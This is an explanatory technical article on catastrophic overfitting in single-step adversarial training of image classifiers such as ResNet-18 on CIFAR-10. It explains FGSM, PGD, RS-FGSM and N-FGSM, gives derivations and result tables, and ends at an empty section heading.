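# Preventing catastrophic overfitting in single-step adversarial training: noise, regularizers, step control and early stopping

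## What is catastrophic overfitting, and why does single-step training collapse?

Catastrophic overfitting is a failure of adversarial training, the most widely used way of making neural networks resist small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. An image classifier that labels ordinary photographs well will often mislabel them after an attacker changes each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training makes such changes to the training images as the network learns, and trains it to label the changed images correctly. Strong attacks take a lot of computation, so researchers have tried training against the fastest attack available, which takes a single gradient step. This works for a while, but then, often within one pass through the training data, the network loses nearly all its resistance to stronger attacks while still resisting the weak attack used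 in training.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named catastrophic overfitting in *Fast Is Better than Free*. They used the term for a sudden drop to 0% in accuracy under a multi-step attack, even on the training images. The definition in *SORA* (2026) also includes a rapid rise in accuracy under the single-step attack. Robust overfitting is a slower problem, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reserves that term for a gradual decline in robust accuracy.

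Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-18, a convolutional network of modest size.

### The training objective and two attacks on it

Write x for an image, y for its correct label, θ for the network's weights and ℓ for the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make small the worst loss an attacker can cause:

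$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

The perturbation δ is the change the attacker adds to the image, and the budget ε is the largest change allowed to any one pixel value. The perturbations within this budget form the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255.

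Gradient descent on the weights handles the outer minimization. The inner maximization is harder because finding the true worst perturbation for a deep network is NP-hard, so training has to approximate it with an attack.

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel value by the full budget:

$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x, y; \theta)\big)$$

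Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient before each one:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big[\delta + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x+\delta, y; \theta)\big)\big]$$

The projection Π clips any pixel change that exceeds ε back to that limit. PGD-10 is PGD with ten steps. For a stronger test, evaluators add steps, restart the attack from several random points and keep the worst result.

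The extra steps make PGD training slow. Each one needs a forward pass through the whole network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient, which together take about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) estimate that k-step training takes roughly k+1 times as much computation as standard training, with k forward-backward passes to build the attack and one to update the weights, so FGSM, which takes a single step, needs two. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a large network took 780 minutes to train normally and 5,418 minutes with PGD-7, nearly seven times as long.

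Wong and colleagues trained one network with plain FGSM in about 12 minutes and another with PGD-7 in about 69, using a single graphics card and the same general speed-ups for both methods. The FGSM network classified 85.18% of clean images correctly, compared with 82.46% for the PGD-7 network. But under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, the FGSM network's accuracy fell to 0.00%, while the PGD-7 network's was 50.69%.

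### When one step is enough, and when it is not

FGSM is an optimal attack if the gradient of the loss is constant throughout the ℓ∞ ball. Close to x, the loss is approximately ℓ(x) + g·δ, where g is the gradient at x and δ is the perturbation. The product g·δ is a sum with one term per pixel value, and the budget limits each pixel value separately, so the attacker can maximize each term on its own by choosing +ε where the gradient entry is positive and −ε where it is negative. This is the FGSM perturbation. When the gradient is constant, the approximation is exact, so PGD cannot find a higher loss within the ball, however many steps it takes.

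This condition is local linearity. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked it during training with a measure they named gradient alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy, averaged over images. It equals one when the loss is linear inside the ball. It falls to about zero when the two gradients are nearly perpendicular, and the gradient at the original image then gives the attacker almost no information about the loss a few brightness levels away.

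A one-dimensional example shows what goes wrong. Take a two-class classifier whose input is a single pixel value, with a budget of 8 brightness levels, and suppose that for changes δ between 0 and 8 the loss is

$$\ell(\delta) = 0.1 + \frac{\delta\,(8-\delta)}{8}$$

while for negative δ it only falls. At δ = 0 the loss is 0.1, which corresponds to about 90% probability on the correct class, and the slope is 1. FGSM follows the slope and jumps to δ = 8. Had the loss been linear, it would have reached 8.1 there. In fact it is 0.1 again, exactly as for the untouched input. PGD with steps of 2 moves to δ = 2, where the slope is still positive, then to δ = 4, where the slope is zero, and stops. The loss there is 2.1, the correct class has a probability of about 12%, and the classifier is wrong.

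The FGSM example's loss is already 0.1, so training on it corrects almost nothing and leaves the hump at δ = 4 in place. Real collapsed networks have roughly this shape. When Wong and colleagues ran PGD against a collapsed network, which had in effect overfitted to one step length, the perturbations it found tended to lie between zero and the edge of the budget. Against a robust network, they gathered near the edge.

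The training objective does nothing to rule this shape out. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, made the point three years before the failure had its present name. Once FGSM stands in for the inner maximum, a sufficiently flexible network can bring the training loss close to zero in two quite different ways. It can become robust, so that no perturbation in the ball causes a high loss. Or it can bend its loss surface so that

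$$\ell(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta)$$

and the attack returns harmless perturbations. The second route is open because the weights determine the attack as well as the answer to it.

Their measurements came from Inception v3, an image network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection with a single-step attack closely related to FGSM. The cosine between single-step and multi-step perturbations averaged 0.13 in an ordinary copy of the network and 0.02 in the adversarially trained copy. The trained copy had larger gradients, so a flat surface can't be the reason. Its perturbations had themselves also become weaker, since an undefended Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the examples computed on the ordinary copy and 31.1% of those computed on the trained one. This shows that the degenerate solution exists and that training can move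 towards it, but it doesn't explain why a network should first become robust and then lose that robustness within an epoch.

### One collapse, batch by batch

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) records the collapse in the most detail. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at the usual budget of 8/255, and measured its accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images once per epoch. That accuracy fell from 45% to 0.5% between one epoch and the next. The network still resisted the FGSM attack used in training, so the collapse did not appear in the training log.

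Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights much more often. With checkpoints every 25 batches, the fall took 75 batches. In a series with checkpoints every 100 batches, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% between the last healthy checkpoint and the next. Over the same interval, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, and the cosine between the training attack's direction and that of a PGD-10 attack dropped from 0.82 to 0.00. Across three random seeds, the collapse came at epochs 19 to 21 of 100.

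Over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 while PGD-10 accuracy held steady. The images became vulnerable quickly but not all at once, although the change looks instantaneous when measured once per epoch. Of the images the network had classified robustly, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. The early losses were mostly images on which the correct class had led its nearest rival by a small margin. In a second, independently trained network, images became vulnerable in a similar order.

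Andriushchenko and Flammarion had earlier recorded a similar collapse in a ResNet-18, around epoch 23 of 30. PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, and gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%. The single step was therefore nearly as strong as PGD for more than twenty epochs, which is why the network became robust before it collapsed.

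### The end state is gradient masking

A network that has collapsed is still easy to fool, but its gradient no longer helps an attacker find the inputs that fool it. This is called gradient masking, a term that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) applies to any defence that "does not have useful gradients" for building adversarial examples. An attacker who searches differently will still find them. The paper distinguishes masking that a designer builds in, for instance with an operation that has no derivative, from masking that a network learns in training. Catastrophic overfitting is an unintended case of the learned kind.

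One of their warning signs is an attack that works better without access to the network's own gradients than with it. Tramèr and colleagues had found this in their adversarially trained Inception v3, which had an error rate of 26.6% on single-step perturbations computed from its own gradients and 36.3% on those computed from an undefended Inception v4.

In the collapse that Pan recorded, the masking also defeated some multi-step attacks. Under a PGD attack with three steps of 2/255, measured accuracy rose to 86% while PGD-10 was breaking the network, so anyone testing with the three-step attack would have concluded that the network was improving. This is a reason to distrust robustness figures from short attacks, and it is why later comparisons rely on AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks.

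Masking also accounts for the rise in clean accuracy. Making a network robust normally reduces its accuracy on unperturbed images by some amount. Pan argues that once the training attack no longer works, the network is in effect training on clean data, so it no longer loses that accuracy.

### What drives the network there

In the simplest account, FGSM training fails because the network becomes strongly nonlinear around its training images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that this doesn't require depth or many parameters by producing the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, which was small enough to inspect directly. One filter had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies pixel noise, and its weights had grown far larger than those of the others. On a clean image, most of its outputs were negative, and the activation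 function set them to zero. A little random noise made nearly half of them positive, so a different set of units became active and the gradient changed direction. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 back to 0.71. This also helps explain why the early epochs go well, since newly initialized networks start with high alignment (about 0.85 for ResNet-18). In deep networks, however, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse to particular filters, and they did not explain what makes a network become nonlinear.

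Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked for that cause in the data. They added a faint pattern of strength β to every CIFAR-10 image, which depended only on the image's class. FGSM training on the original images does not collapse at budgets ε of 4/255 and 6/255, but with the pattern added, robust accuracy fell to zero when β was close to ε. Training did not collapse when β was much smaller than ε, where the network ignored the pattern, or much larger, where the pattern alone was enough for robust classification. When β is close to ε, the pattern makes clean images easy to classify but is not robust, so a robust classifier has to use the photograph as well. The network used both before the collapse but only the pattern afterwards, much as a network with no adversarial training does. They conclude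 that the collapse is a shortcut by which a network avoids learning complex robust features. They caused the collapse by intervening and repeated it on other datasets and a larger network, which is stronger evidence than a correlation seen during training, although planted patterns are much cleaner than anything in natural photographs.

A third explanation concerns what the perturbation contains. FGSM computes the perturbation from the correct label and the network's current weights, so it can carry information about both. He, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that a collapsing network learns to use this information, a process they call self-fitting. To test this, they gave each image a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation that should push the network away from that label, and checked whether the network output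 the label anyway. A normally trained network should do so less than 10% of the time. Networks that had collapsed at a budget of 8/255 did so about 40% of the time, and those that had collapsed at 16/255 did so more than 90% of the time.

He and colleagues also traced part of the collapse to a single first-layer channel. They took a collapsed ResNet-18, with 75.9% clean accuracy and 99.3% accuracy under FGSM, and removed the first-layer channel whose output varied most. FGSM accuracy fell to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 points. The same operation on a healthy network lowered FGSM accuracy by 2.6 points. Before the removal, the FGSM perturbation had helped the collapsed network, raising its accuracy from about 76% on clean images to 99%. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the training attack simply stops having an effect. The size of this benefit may well vary between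 training recipes, since He and colleagues switched off weight decay, a common restraint on the size of the weights, to reproduce the collapse reliably. They also produced collapses in multi-step training when each step was 12/255 or larger under a 16/255 budget, so the failure can occur outside single-step training, though that is where it usually occurs.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, extend this idea by comparing the collapse to a backdoor attack. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a small pattern, the trigger, in part of the training data so that the trained network assigns a chosen class to any input containing it. They argue that FGSM perturbations come to contain a weak trigger for each class. To test this, they kept a running average of each class's perturbations and penalized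 whatever the perturbations had in common with that average. In RS-FGSM, a version of FGSM that starts from random noise, the penalty raised the final network's accuracy under PGD-10 from 0.00% to 33.99% at a budget of 16/255.

That result fits the backdoor account but doesn't prove it, because quite different penalties also prevent the collapse, and a remedy can work for reasons other than the one that inspired it. Zhao and colleagues also found that the perturbations for different classes were distinct in stable networks but overlapped almost completely in collapsed ones. This is hard to reconcile with strong triggers, though they reply that the triggers make up only a small part of each perturbation. Collapsed networks do resemble backdoored ones, but the self-fitting experiments remain more direct evidence that these networks take labels from the perturbation.

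More than one of these explanations can be true. A network that infers the label from an FGSM perturbation must respond very differently at x and at the end of the step, which is another way of describing a strongly nonlinear loss. The overgrown filter in the four-filter network led He and colleagues to look for a similar part, and they found and removed a dominant channel. The planted-pattern account explains why a network might favour an easier route, and self-fitting could be that route. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that, at the moment of collapse, the network also loses nearly all the features it had been using for several classes at once. Pan's own explanation, that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, is compatible with all of these. None of the explanations yet predicts when a given run will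 collapse. The statistical warning signs that Pan tried at epoch resolution appeared in only three of 11 collapsed runs in logs from a public benchmark.

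## Does starting the attack from a random point prevent the collapse?

The simplest remedy for the collapse changes only the attack's starting point, from zero to uniform random noise. Wong and colleagues found this method, known as RS-FGSM, by asking why the "free" adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues produced robust networks when plain FGSM did not, although both take full-sized single steps. One difference is that free training never resets the perturbation, so each attack starts from the last one's result, even when that result came from a different batch of images. A perturbation computed for other images is unlikely to be a good first guess, so Wong and colleagues suspected that any nonzero start would help.

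### The algorithm and its results

For each batch of images x with labels y, RS-FGSM does the following:

1. Draw a starting change η for every pixel value, uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the noisy image x + η, and move every pixel value by α in the direction of its sign: δ = η + α · sign(∇ℓ(x + η, y; θ)).
3. Clip every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Update the network's weights on x + δ.

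Starting from a random point takes the same two forward-backward passes as plain FGSM. The recommended step is α = 1.25ε, or 10/255 at the usual budget of ε = 8/255. The step can be larger than ε because many pixels start with a perturbation of the opposite sign from the one the attack is moving toward. A perturbation that starts at −ε would need a step of 2ε to reach +ε.

Wong and colleagues compared several ways of starting the attack and several step sizes on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. They tested with 50-step PGD and ten restarts, and averaged the results over three seeds.

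| Training attack | Step size α | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from random noise | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from random noise | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from random noise | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
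| PGD-7 | – | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Starting from a random point (RS-FGSM) recovered most of the missing robustness without extra computation. Wong and colleagues call it as effective as PGD training. That holds against the 45.80% robust accuracy in the original PGD paper, but that figure came from a weaker attack on a different network. Their own PGD-7 network was 4.6 points more robust than their RS-FGSM network. RS-FGSM's advantage is speed. It reached 45% robust accuracy in 15 epochs and 6.3 minutes, while PGD-7 needed 17.5 minutes with the same speed-ups.

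They also checked that the robustness was not due to gradient masking. They trained networks on MNIST handwritten digits that were small enough for an exact solver to determine the share of images that no perturbation within the budget could make the network misclassify. At a budget of 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that share was 96.8% for RS-FGSM and 96.7% for PGD training.

On ImageNet, RS-FGSM trained a 50-layer network in 12.1 hours on four graphics cards, compared with 52.2 hours for free training. Its PGD accuracy was 43.4% at a budget of 2/255 and 30.2% at 4/255, close to free training's 43.3% and 31.1%. These results show that single-step training works at that scale. They provide little evidence that the random start prevents collapse, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion later trained with plain FGSM at the same two budgets and saw no collapse, with accuracies of 42.1%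 and 30.6%.

Wong and colleagues varied the step size α from 1/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10. Robustness improved up to 10/255 and fell to zero above 11/255. At 16/255, which is 2ε, every pixel value reaches the edge of the budget wherever it started, so the perturbation is a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, with every entry at −ε or +ε, as in plain FGSM. They concluded that training examples must "span the entire threat model", because a network trained only on changes of −ε, 0 and +ε learns to resist only those.

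### At larger budgets the collapse returns

Andriushchenko and Flammarion disputed both the random start as a remedy and the explanation for it. They trained networks at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255, with five seeds each and the recommended step of 1.25ε. Plain FGSM worked up to 6/255. The random start extended that to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. The standard CIFAR-10 test uses 8/255, which is in the narrow range where the random start helps.

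Even with each run stopped before its collapse, RS-FGSM reached only 22.24% accuracy under PGD at 16/255, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, RS-FGSM collapsed even at 8/255, with 95.38% clean accuracy and 0.00% under PGD. Failures like these led Andriushchenko and Flammarion to propose GradAlign, a penalty on misaligned gradients.

### How much a random start shortens the perturbation

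One proposed explanation for why a random start partly prevents the collapse is that it makes the perturbation shorter. A short calculation gives the size of this effect.

Take one pixel value and suppose that its gradient is positive, so the attack increases it. The start η is uniform between −ε and ε, the step moves it to η + α, and clipping returns anything above ε to ε. A share α/(2ε) of the starting points overshoot, and each of them ends with a squared change of ε². The rest land evenly between α − ε and ε. For any α up to 2ε, the mean squared change is therefore

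$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\Big[\alpha\,\varepsilon^2 + \int_{\alpha-\varepsilon}^{\varepsilon} u^2\,du\Big] = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}$$

A negative gradient gives the same result by symmetry. With α = 0 only the noise remains, and the formula gives ε²/3. With α = 2ε it gives ε², the value for plain FGSM. At the recommended α = 1.25ε,

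$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = (0.333 + 0.781 - 0.326)\,\varepsilon^2 = 0.789\,\varepsilon^2$$

The root mean square change is 0.89ε, or about 7.1/255 when ε is 8/255. Plain FGSM changes every pixel value by the full 8/255.

This agrees with the lemma that Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove. They multiply the same expression by the number of pixel values and take the square root, which gives an upper bound on the expected length of the whole perturbation. For an image with thousands of pixel values, the bound is nearly exact. The calculation assumes that the noise in a pixel value doesn't affect the sign of its gradient, which is true for a linear loss but only approximately true otherwise. Even when this assumption fails, clipping prevents the perturbation from being longer than FGSM's.

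The perturbation's length matters because FGSM's linear approximation leaves out curvature. For a smooth loss, the first neglected term is ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, and it grows with the square of the length. In a given direction, cutting the mean squared change to 0.789ε² reduces this term by about 21%. Real networks are not smooth in this way, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured the error directly. They took corner perturbations of 512 test images and set more and more entries to zero, which shortens the perturbation while leaving its largest entry at ε. The approximation error depended strongly on length, especially for perturbations computed by FGSM.

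### Does the randomness itself matter?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether training examples must fill the whole ball by modifying PGD-10 training so that each finished perturbation was moved to a corner, where every input value changes by either −ε or +ε. The network reached 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training, so intermediate changes are not necessary for robustness. However, PGD-10 uses ten gradients to find its corner. The experiment does not show whether including intermediate changes helps a single-gradient attack, which finds a poor corner once the loss becomes nonlinear.

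Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran a more direct test, which kept the shorter perturbations but removed the random start. They trained with plain FGSM and a step of 7/255, and tested at the full 8/255. Accuracy under PGD was 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% for RS-FGSM, compared with 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step. All three used early stopping, so these figures measure robustness before any collapse, not whether a network would collapse later. In runs without early stopping, networks trained with shorter steps stayed robust to perturbation budgets well above the step size.

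At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a slightly shorter step does as well as a random start, so randomness is not necessary. But a random start may do more than shorten the perturbation. RS-FGSM still worked at a budget of 9/255, where its root mean square change, calculated from the formula, is 8.0/255. Plain FGSM makes changes of exactly that size at a budget of 8/255, and it collapses.

An MNIST experiment by Wong and colleagues is even harder to explain by length. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier tried a different random start, which began at a random corner of a box half the size of the budget and then took a half-sized step. Wong and colleagues tested each type of start with each step size, using ten seeds and a budget of 0.3. The third column below applies the previous section's reasoning to each combination, ignoring the limits at pure black and white.

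| Start | Step size | Mean squared change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | ε/2 | 0.44ε² | 72.92 ± 10.40% |
| Random corner at ε/2 | ε/2 | 0.50ε² | 34.58 ± 36.06% |
| Random corner at ε/2 | ε | 0.63ε² | 26.53 ± 32.48% |
| Uniform noise | ε | 0.67ε² | 86.21 ± 0.75% |

The longest perturbations gave the best and most consistent results. The uniform noise separates the good rows from the bad ones, as the diversity explanation predicts.

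Yet one of the CIFAR-10 results in the first table counts against that explanation. When the attack starts from the previous batch's perturbation and takes steps of exactly ε, clipping soon leaves almost every change at −ε, 0 or +ε. Wong and colleagues blamed the failures on this restricted set of values, but the network still reached 42.37%. If the gradient signs in successive batches are unrelated, about a third of the changes are zero, and the mean squared change is 0.67ε². A uniform random start with the same step size gives the same mean squared change and reached a similar 44.01%.

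Later work has added to the doubts about perturbation length as the explanation. *Make Some Noise* (De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) introduced N-FGSM, which uses larger noise and no clipping. Its perturbations are longer on average than those of RS-FGSM, but it avoided the collapse at budgets where RS-FGSM failed. *SORA* attributes this to the varied sizes of the perturbations, which make it harder for a network to adapt to one particular step length.

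Neither explanation accounts for Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ImageNet result at a budget of 6/255. RS-FGSM collapsed around the third epoch and finished with 0.1% accuracy under PGD, while plain FGSM finished with 20.6%, even though its perturbations were longer and less varied. They did not repeat the experiment with other seeds because of the computation required, so the result may be a fluke. Shorter perturbations are enough to explain the benefit at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but they do not predict in every setting whether single-step training will avoid collapse.

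### Longer training

The CIFAR-10 experiments described so far lasted about 30 epochs, with a learning rate that rose and then fell to zero. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (Li, Jana and colleagues, 2020) tried RS-FGSM on a 100-epoch schedule like those normally used for PGD training, with the learning rate cut tenfold at epochs 50 and 75. All 25 runs, each with a different seed, collapsed before epoch 70.

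Li and colleagues also measured robustness every ten batches during the last five epochs of 30-epoch runs. In one run that had seemed healthy when measured once per epoch, robustness dropped suddenly and recovered within a few batches. In a failed run, it dropped and did not recover. They conclude that the random start doesn't always prevent the collapse but can reverse it. Even when the gradient at the original image is useless, the gradient at a nearby random point may still lead to a harmful perturbation, and training on that perturbation restores robustness.

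In one experiment, training used plain FGSM with no random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever robustness fell. The network collapsed and recovered several times but stayed robust overall. Adding a random start while keeping the PGD switching made collapses much rarer. With the random start alone, the network collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches. A random start therefore makes collapses less frequent, but any one of them can still be permanent, and longer runs have more of them.

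This would also explain why results at 8/255 differ so much between labs. De Jorge and colleagues report that RS-FGSM fails at that budget on CIFAR-10, where both earlier groups had found that it worked. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) measured a standard deviation of 5.33 points across seeds under AutoAttack. In *SORA*, RS-FGSM's average accuracy under attack ranges from 42.48% on one 18-layer network to 14.15% on a closely related one.

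A random start is a reasonable choice for a short run with a small perturbation budget, since it adds almost no computation and usually delays the collapse. It does not protect against the collapse on CIFAR-10 at 10/255 or above, and even at 8/255 a different network or a longer schedule can bring the collapse back. When using a random start, it is therefore worth testing the network with a multi-step attack during training.

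## Does larger or better-chosen starting noise do better?

RS-FGSM keeps its random start inside the budget and clips the final perturbation, so the noise and the attack must share that budget. De Jorge and colleagues removed this limit in N-FGSM. They treat the noise as data augmentation, like random crops and flips, and attack the noisy image as if it were the original. On this view, the noise can exceed the budget and the total change doesn't need clipping. Other researchers have chosen the start instead of drawing it at random, for example by reusing an earlier perturbation. Both approaches improve on RS-FGSM, but the chosen starts usually come with an added penalty, which explains much of their advantage.

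### How N-FGSM works

For each batch of images x with labels y, N-FGSM does the following:

1. Draw a noise value η for every pixel value, uniformly between −k and k. The default is k = 2ε, or 16/255 at the usual budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the noisy image x + η, and move every pixel value by α = ε in the direction of its sign: δ = η + α · sign(∇ℓ(x + η, y; θ)).
3. Update the network's weights on x + δ, without clipping δ to the budget.

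The method takes as much computation as plain FGSM.

Clipping weakens the gradient step more when the starting noise is large. Suppose the budget is 8 brightness levels, the noise on one pixel value lies between −16 and 16, and the gradient is positive, so the gradient step adds 8. If the noise is above 8, clipping returns it to 8 with or without the step, so the gradient has no effect. If the noise is between 0 and 8, clipping cuts the step short. Averaged over all starting values, the step moves the clipped value by only 4 levels. With noise limited to 8 levels, as in RS-FGSM, the average is 6. Without clipping, the step always moves the value by 8.

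De Jorge and colleagues found this effect in real training by comparing each full perturbation with the noise alone. Clipping reduced the contribution of the gradient step. It also lowered robust accuracy in CIFAR-10 training at 8/255, and the drop was larger with more noise.

### Noise size, step size and clipping

Their ablation on CIFAR-10 varied the noise and the step separately, with no clipping. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts at a budget of 8/255, averaged over three seeds.

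| Noise size k | Step 6/255 | Step 8/255 | Step 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 85.52% / 44.14% | 81.54% / 47.93% | 82.81% / 0.00% |
| 8/255 | 85.03% / 44.44% | 81.57% / 48.16% | 77.32% / 49.68% |
| 16/255 | 84.49% / 44.44% | 80.58% / 48.12% | 76.49% / 49.77% |

As long as training doesn't collapse, robustness depends on the step size and hardly at all on the noise. The noise determines how large the step can be before training collapses. With a step of 10/255, training collapsed with noise of 4/255 but not with 8/255, and with a step of 12/255 it collapsed even with noise of 8/255. Without noise, training also collapsed at the larger steps. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gave almost the same results, so the sharp cut-off of uniform noise isn't important.

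The cell with noise of 8/255 and a step of 10/255 uses the same noise and step as RS-FGSM, so clipping is the only difference. In the same experiments, RS-FGSM's robust accuracy was 3.6 points lower, at 46.08%, but its clean accuracy was almost 7 points higher, at 84.05%. Interpolating between N-FGSM's results for steps of 6/255 and 8/255 would give about the same two accuracies, so at this budget removing the clipping mostly trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. Large, unclipped noise helps mainly at budgets where RS-FGSM collapses.

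Networks trained on noisy images without a gradient step gained some robustness to very small perturbations but little to larger ones, so noise cannot replace the attack. Noise reduces clean accuracy much less than an adversarial perturbation of similar size, which is why N-FGSM can use so much of it.

### Results from 2/255 to 16/255

De Jorge and colleagues compared N-FGSM with the GradAlign penalty, which takes about three times as much computation. They trained an 18-layer network at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and up to 12/255 on SVHN. The table gives accuracy under the same PGD attack for some of these budgets.

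| Dataset | Budget | RS-FGSM | GradAlign | N-FGSM | PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 78.64% | 79.16% | 79.43% | 79.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 46.08% | 48.14% | 48.12% | 51.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12/255 | 0.00% | 34.51% | 36.43% | 39.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 0.00% | 26.64% | 27.67% | 32.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2/255 | 50.13% | 51.31% | 51.02% | 51.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.01% | 25.80% | 26.46% | 28.55% |
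| CIFAR-100 | 16/255 | 0.00% | 13.62% | 14.34% | 16.59% |
| SVHN | 2/255 | 86.16% | 86.43% | 86.44% | 86.94% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 0.00% | 43.85% | 45.63% | 53.95% |
| SVHN | 12/255 | 0.00% | 23.62% | 26.13% | 37.65% |

N-FGSM avoided the collapse at every budget. It roughly matched GradAlign at small budgets and led by one to three points at most of the larger ones. Some of this lead again comes from trading away clean accuracy. At 12/255 on CIFAR-10, for example, clean accuracy was 73.29% for GradAlign and 71.46% for N-FGSM. Under AutoAttack, the two methods were nearly equal at 8/255 (44.36% for N-FGSM and 44.11% for GradAlign), and N-FGSM led by 1.8 points at 12/255. PGD-10 training was more robust than either, and its lead grew with the budget, reaching 11.5 points over N-FGSM on SVHN at 12/255.

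De Jorge and colleagues write that RS-FGSM fails on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but their results show this only for a larger network, WideResNet-28-10. On the 18-layer network, it collapsed at 10/255, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found.

N-FGSM needed little tuning. Noise of 2ε worked on the 18-layer network in every case except SVHN at 12/255, which needed 3ε, whereas GradAlign needed a different penalty weight for each budget. On a longer training schedule, N-FGSM's robust accuracy peaked at 48.48% and ended at 36.56%. This decline was robust overfitting, which also occurs in PGD training, rather than catastrophic overfitting.

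On ImageNet at 6/255, N-FGSM reached 17.12%, RS-FGSM 16.49% and plain FGSM 0.08%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that plain FGSM did better than RS-FGSM, so the outcome at this budget evidently depends on details of the training run.

### The perturbation is longer than FGSM's

Andriushchenko and Flammarion had argued that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation. N-FGSM makes it longer. Take one pixel value whose gradient is positive, so that its final change is η + α. Since η is uniform between −k and k, it has a mean of zero and a mean square of k²/3, and therefore

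$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \mathbb{E}[\eta^2] + 2\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\eta] + \alpha^2 = \frac{k^2}{3} + \alpha^2$$

A negative gradient gives the same result. With the default settings k = 2ε and α = ε,

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \frac{4\varepsilon^2}{3} + \varepsilon^2 = \frac{7\varepsilon^2}{3}$$

The root mean square change is 1.53ε, or about 12.2/255 at a budget of 8/255, compared with 8/255 for plain FGSM and about 7.1/255 for RS-FGSM. The calculation uses the same assumption about gradient signs as the RS-FGSM calculation. De Jorge and colleagues also estimated the lengths by random sampling and got values very close to those from the formula.

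When the gradient is positive, the final change is equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and 3ε. Half of all pixel values therefore end up outside the budget, and a quarter move opposite to the attack.

N-FGSM's gradient step is no shorter than plain FGSM's, because both change every pixel value by ε. The length of this step is arguably more relevant than the total length, since N-FGSM computes its gradient at the noisy image and the linear approximation only has to hold over the step from there. N-FGSM must therefore work in some way other than shortening, whichever length is measured.

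Longer perturbations alone do not prevent catastrophic overfitting. De Jorge and colleagues trained plain FGSM and RS-FGSM at a budget of 12/255 and tested them at 8/255, and both had 0% robust accuracy. With the larger training budget, GradAlign's robust accuracy rose from 48.14% to 50.60%, but its clean accuracy fell from 81.90% to 73.29%.

### Why might larger noise help?

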